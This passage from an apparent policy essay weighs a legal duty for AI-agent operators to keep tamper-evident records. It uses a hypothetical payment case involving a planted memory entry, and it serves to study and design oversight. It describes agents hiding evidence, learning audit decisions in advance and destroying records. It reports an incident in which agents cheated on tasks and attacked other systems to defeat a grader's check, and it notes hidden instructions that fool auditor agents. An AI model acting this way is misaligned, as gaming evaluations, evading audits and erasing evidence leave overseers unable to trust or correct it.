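With a 10% audit rate, both agents do best by violating openly, and audits catch each of them 10% of the time. With a 30% audit rate, the agent with the smaller gain does better by following the rules. The other still violates but now hides the evidence, so audits catch it only 7.5% of the time (30% × 0.25).

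Gans and Holden prove that, in their fuller model, stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents that still commit them to conceal more. The share of those agents that get caught can fall, and the harm they do to third parties can rise. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that a regulator seeing fewer violations caught can't assume that the problem has gone away.

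Durable evidence changes this result. To deter a violation, the audit rate must be at least (G − c) / (d × S) for every method of hiding it. Deterring the hidden violation by the agent with a gain of 10 would require an impossible audit rate of 160%. If hiding destroyed no evidence, d would stay at 1 and an audit rate of 50% would be enough. If a quarter of the evidence survived, the provider could instead raise the penalty to 3,200 and audit 1% of the time. But if the agent could destroy all the evidence for less than it gained from the violation, no audit rate or penalty would deter it.

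This is a reason to keep checkpoints where the agent can't change them. The auditor must also penalise a broken chain, or an agent could avoid punishment by destroying the entry that incriminates it.

For rare audits to work in the model, the agent must also be unable to find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. In the simplified version, suppose the agent that gains 10 from a violation can learn the audit decision at a cost of 1. It then breaks the rule only when it knows it won't be audited, so the penalty never applies. Audits would have to cover at least 90% of tasks to make this unprofitable, however large the penalty.

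The Hugging Face incident shows that durable evidence isn't enough. Many agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means but expected a check on how they got them. They attacked other systems largely to learn how the scoring worked and how to defeat that check, which OpenAI's grader did not in fact make. Gans and Holden conclude that evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the other two conditions failed. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, and OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, so learning how it worked was worthwhile. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing, so an agent had little to lose by cheating. Giving credit for stopping would have reduced the incentive to cheat.

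These results are theoretical predictions that depend on how agents respond to penalties. The agent in the model understands the odds and chooses its best option. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into training may not change a real agent's preferences, and that an agent using the provider's computers may give up nothing by hiding evidence. The furniture maker can't set these penalties because it doesn't train its agent's model. The same logic applies to a dishonest owner, but the fines a business can pay are limited.

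*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) presents a second model of the incident, which also predicts that a more believable check gives agents more reason to tamper with the evidence. A regulator that announced audits before operators had secured their records could therefore encourage tampering.

### The case for a duty

The operator pays for the records, but the people who need them are often outsiders, such as a supplier waiting to be paid. Without a duty to keep records, an operator may therefore keep too few. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that software can record its own activity automatically and in detail, which human employees can't easily do. Agents are therefore well suited to producing the records that such a duty would require.

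*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct its actions, check them against policy and assign responsibility. The paper divides this into five dimensions, applied here to the July payment.

| Dimension | What an auditor asks | In the Alder case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | How much did the agent pay, and to which account? |
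| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Had the harness shown a warning or blocked an earlier attempt? |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Did someone approve the new account, if the policy required it? |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Which people, agents and tools led to the payment? |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Has anyone changed the log? |

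A shortfall in any dimension can make the audit fail. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy check can't return a verdict if the record lacks a field it needs, however many events the log contains. Their scale for integrity runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed ones. A legal rule would have to add an outside checkpoint even to signed records.

Nian and colleagues draw their practical evidence from tools they built. One checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. It works with 14 agent frameworks. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. These results make it hard to argue that such records are impractical, but the team has not yet fully audited a deployed system.

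*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses on the decisions people make about a system. In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version and settings were in use and who approved them, but the evidence is scattered across software logs and email threads. The paper proposes keeping approvals and exceptions in the same tamper-evident record as technical changes. For the furniture maker, such a record could show who had turned on consolidation and whether anyone had assessed the risk. Nian and colleagues point out that this approach records changes to a model rather than each tool call, so the Alder investigation would also need a record of tool calls.

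Some harms become visible only after many small decisions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that finds job candidates, hires some of them and later assesses their performance. Bias might be hard to see in any one decision and become entrenched over time. A lasting record of what the agent remembered about applicants would help reveal it. The paper considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible. It doesn't call for immediate adoption, because these measures could harm privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data.

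Opponents can reply that ordinary liability already gives operators a reason to keep records. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents. If operators had to pay for losses they couldn't explain, many would buy a recorder without being told to. Supporters would answer that this works only if courts put the burden of explanation on the operator. Otherwise, Alder or the bank would have to prove its case with evidence the furniture maker controls.

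### The case against a duty

A certificate that says "tamper-evident" might lead a customer to believe an agent is safe, even though its record could contain false memories or omit important events. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, treats auditing after the fact as necessary but limited. It says people also need to set the agents' permissions beforehand and monitor them as they work.

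An audit can also look more independent than it is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden instruction stops an agent from raising a warning. If the company's audit team checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, the instruction would tend to fool that agent too, so the audit gets the same grade as a self-assessment. An outside firm that uses a different vendor's model and fixed checking rules gets a better grade. This conclusion is reasoned from an example, not measured. Supporters of a duty could respond by proposing that certificates state what the auditor checked and how independent the audit was.

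**Burden on small and open-source developers.** The furniture maker's estimated cost of $2,160 a year might exceed what the agent saves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the value of an autonomous agent. A volunteer who publishes a harness can't know who runs it or make them keep logs.

Free tools would help with integration. Ojewale and colleagues have released an open-source library, and *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes open-source software for an audit trail that a vendor runs and its customer can check. Lawmakers could also place the duty on whoever operates an agent commercially and exempt people who only publish code. The opponents' best answer is that small operators would still have to manage keys and investigate failed checks, or pay another company to do so.

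Operators have an incentive to record less, because they can't lose a case over a log entry they never made. If the rule covers memory entries, an operator might turn off optional warnings or have the agent keep notes in a spreadsheet instead. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes subtler methods, such as delaying reports or letting them drift within a plausible margin of error.

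Heavier penalties may make people more determined to avoid blame. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026) found that escalating penalties for speeding can encourage offenders to name someone else as the driver. A business might similarly blame a shared account or a departed employee for dismissing a warning. A rule could make evasion harder by listing the events an operator must log and requiring a second record of the important ones, but nobody can list every useful event in advance.

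Tamper-evident memory is of little use without auditors. Agents produce actions faster than people can meaningfully review them (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). When several agents work together, a reviewer may understand each log and still not see how the agents reached a decision, because the reasoning is spread across all the logs (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Modest spending on automated monitoring may not help either. In the model from *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a regulator that invests too little keeps detecting violations while the firm keeps redesigning them, so the regulator's workload grows but the harm may not fall.

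A log that nobody reads routinely can still settle a dispute, just as investigators read flight recorders mainly after accidents. It may deter less than a log that someone samples at random, but it costs much less. Demand for audits could create more auditors, and *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs mandatory independent verification in the proposed FRONTIER Act, a US bill. Auditors' methods may still lag behind, because *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

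### Five designs compared

A rule doesn't have to impose every cost at once. The table compares five designs, from no duty to an independent recorder. Each of the last three adds to the one above it.

| Design | Threats it answers | Whom it should cover | Who holds checkpoints | Who may read the records | How to penalise gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | None directly | Nobody, apart from existing duties | Whoever a contract names, if anyone | The operator, and others by contract or court order | Through contracts and existing evidence rules |
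| Duty to log | Accidents and some outside attacks, by helping to trace them | Operators whose agents pay, hire or make other decisions that affect outsiders | Nobody | The operator, and a regulator or court on request | Fines for missing logs, though deletions may go unnoticed |
| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes by an agent or operator | The same operators, with simpler terms for small ones | At least one outside witness, such as a bank or insurer | Witnesses see hashes; a regulator or court sees relevant entries | Fines for late checkpoints and unexplained breaks |
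| Logs plus lineage | Planted memories and copies of them | Operators whose agents keep memory between sessions and read outside material | The same witnesses | As above; people can also ask for data about themselves | The agent can't act on an entry with no recorded source until someone confirms it |
| Independent recorder | Events that a harness or operator omits or invents, where the recorder captures them | Operators of agents that take consequential actions, such as payments above a set amount | The recorder's operator and a separate witness | Parties to a dispute see the relevant fields from both records | The operator must explain any mismatch or lose the benefit of the doubt |

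A duty to log would bring the largest improvement for an operator that now keeps no records. Also requiring tamper evidence would add little to the wholesaler's estimated costs and would expose an owner who alters past entries. Lineage tracking costs more to build, and its benefit depends on how often agents reuse outside material. An independent recorder is the only one of the five designs that could reveal an event the harness never logged. Recording everything this way would be expensive, so this design limits it to consequential actions.

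Who should keep the records depends on where the agent runs. Chan and colleagues note that when people run agents themselves, the companies supplying the computing power or tools may be the only outsiders able to help with oversight. For the furniture maker, using both the bank's records and the model provider's would also keep either company from having the full history.

Penalties for gaps must be larger when checks are less likely to catch them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter someone who cares only about the average outcome. If checks catch a cheat 10% of the time, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, and at 5% it must be at least 19 times. If the owner could save £900 by deleting the June warning and faced a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least £8,100. If the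 owner could secretly draw the sample up to five times, stopping once it missed the deletion, the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. An outside party should therefore choose the sample, after the operator has committed to the log.

Penalising every gap equally would punish operators for genuine crashes. A fairer rule could excuse an outage if the operator reported it promptly and another record supported the explanation. If an unexplained gap covered the disputed event, a court could assume that the missing entry would have favoured the other side. This assumption would go further than the American rule on lost electronic evidence, which requires proof of intent. It would also give the furniture maker a reason to keep the recorder running.

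### Limiting or expiring memory

A regulator could also limit what agents remember. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory store can't carry a planted entry from one task to the next, and its operator has less personal data to protect. Test results also give a more accurate picture of how such an agent will behave in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that single-session tests miss what a model can learn about its situation through persistent memory.

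A milder version is to make entries expire. The agent saved account 9052 on 12 June and used it 21 days later, so a 14-day limit would have removed the entry in time. A 20-day limit might not have, because consolidation created a new entry on 30 June, and the 20 days would have restarted then unless the software counted from the date of the original email. To do that, the software would need a lineage record.

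The same limit would also delete the genuine account number from March, leaving the agent with nothing to compare against a forged invoice that arrived in July. The furniture maker could instead stop the agent from saving bank details and rely on a verified supplier list, but the owner would have to identify every other kind of memory that could cause similar damage.

A limit on memory can also reduce the burden of a logging rule. Lawmakers could waive the lineage requirement for agents that clear their memory after each task and can't keep notes in files or on websites. Payments and other consequential actions would still need a log. The memory store and the log should also have separate expiry dates, or the evidence would disappear along with the memory.
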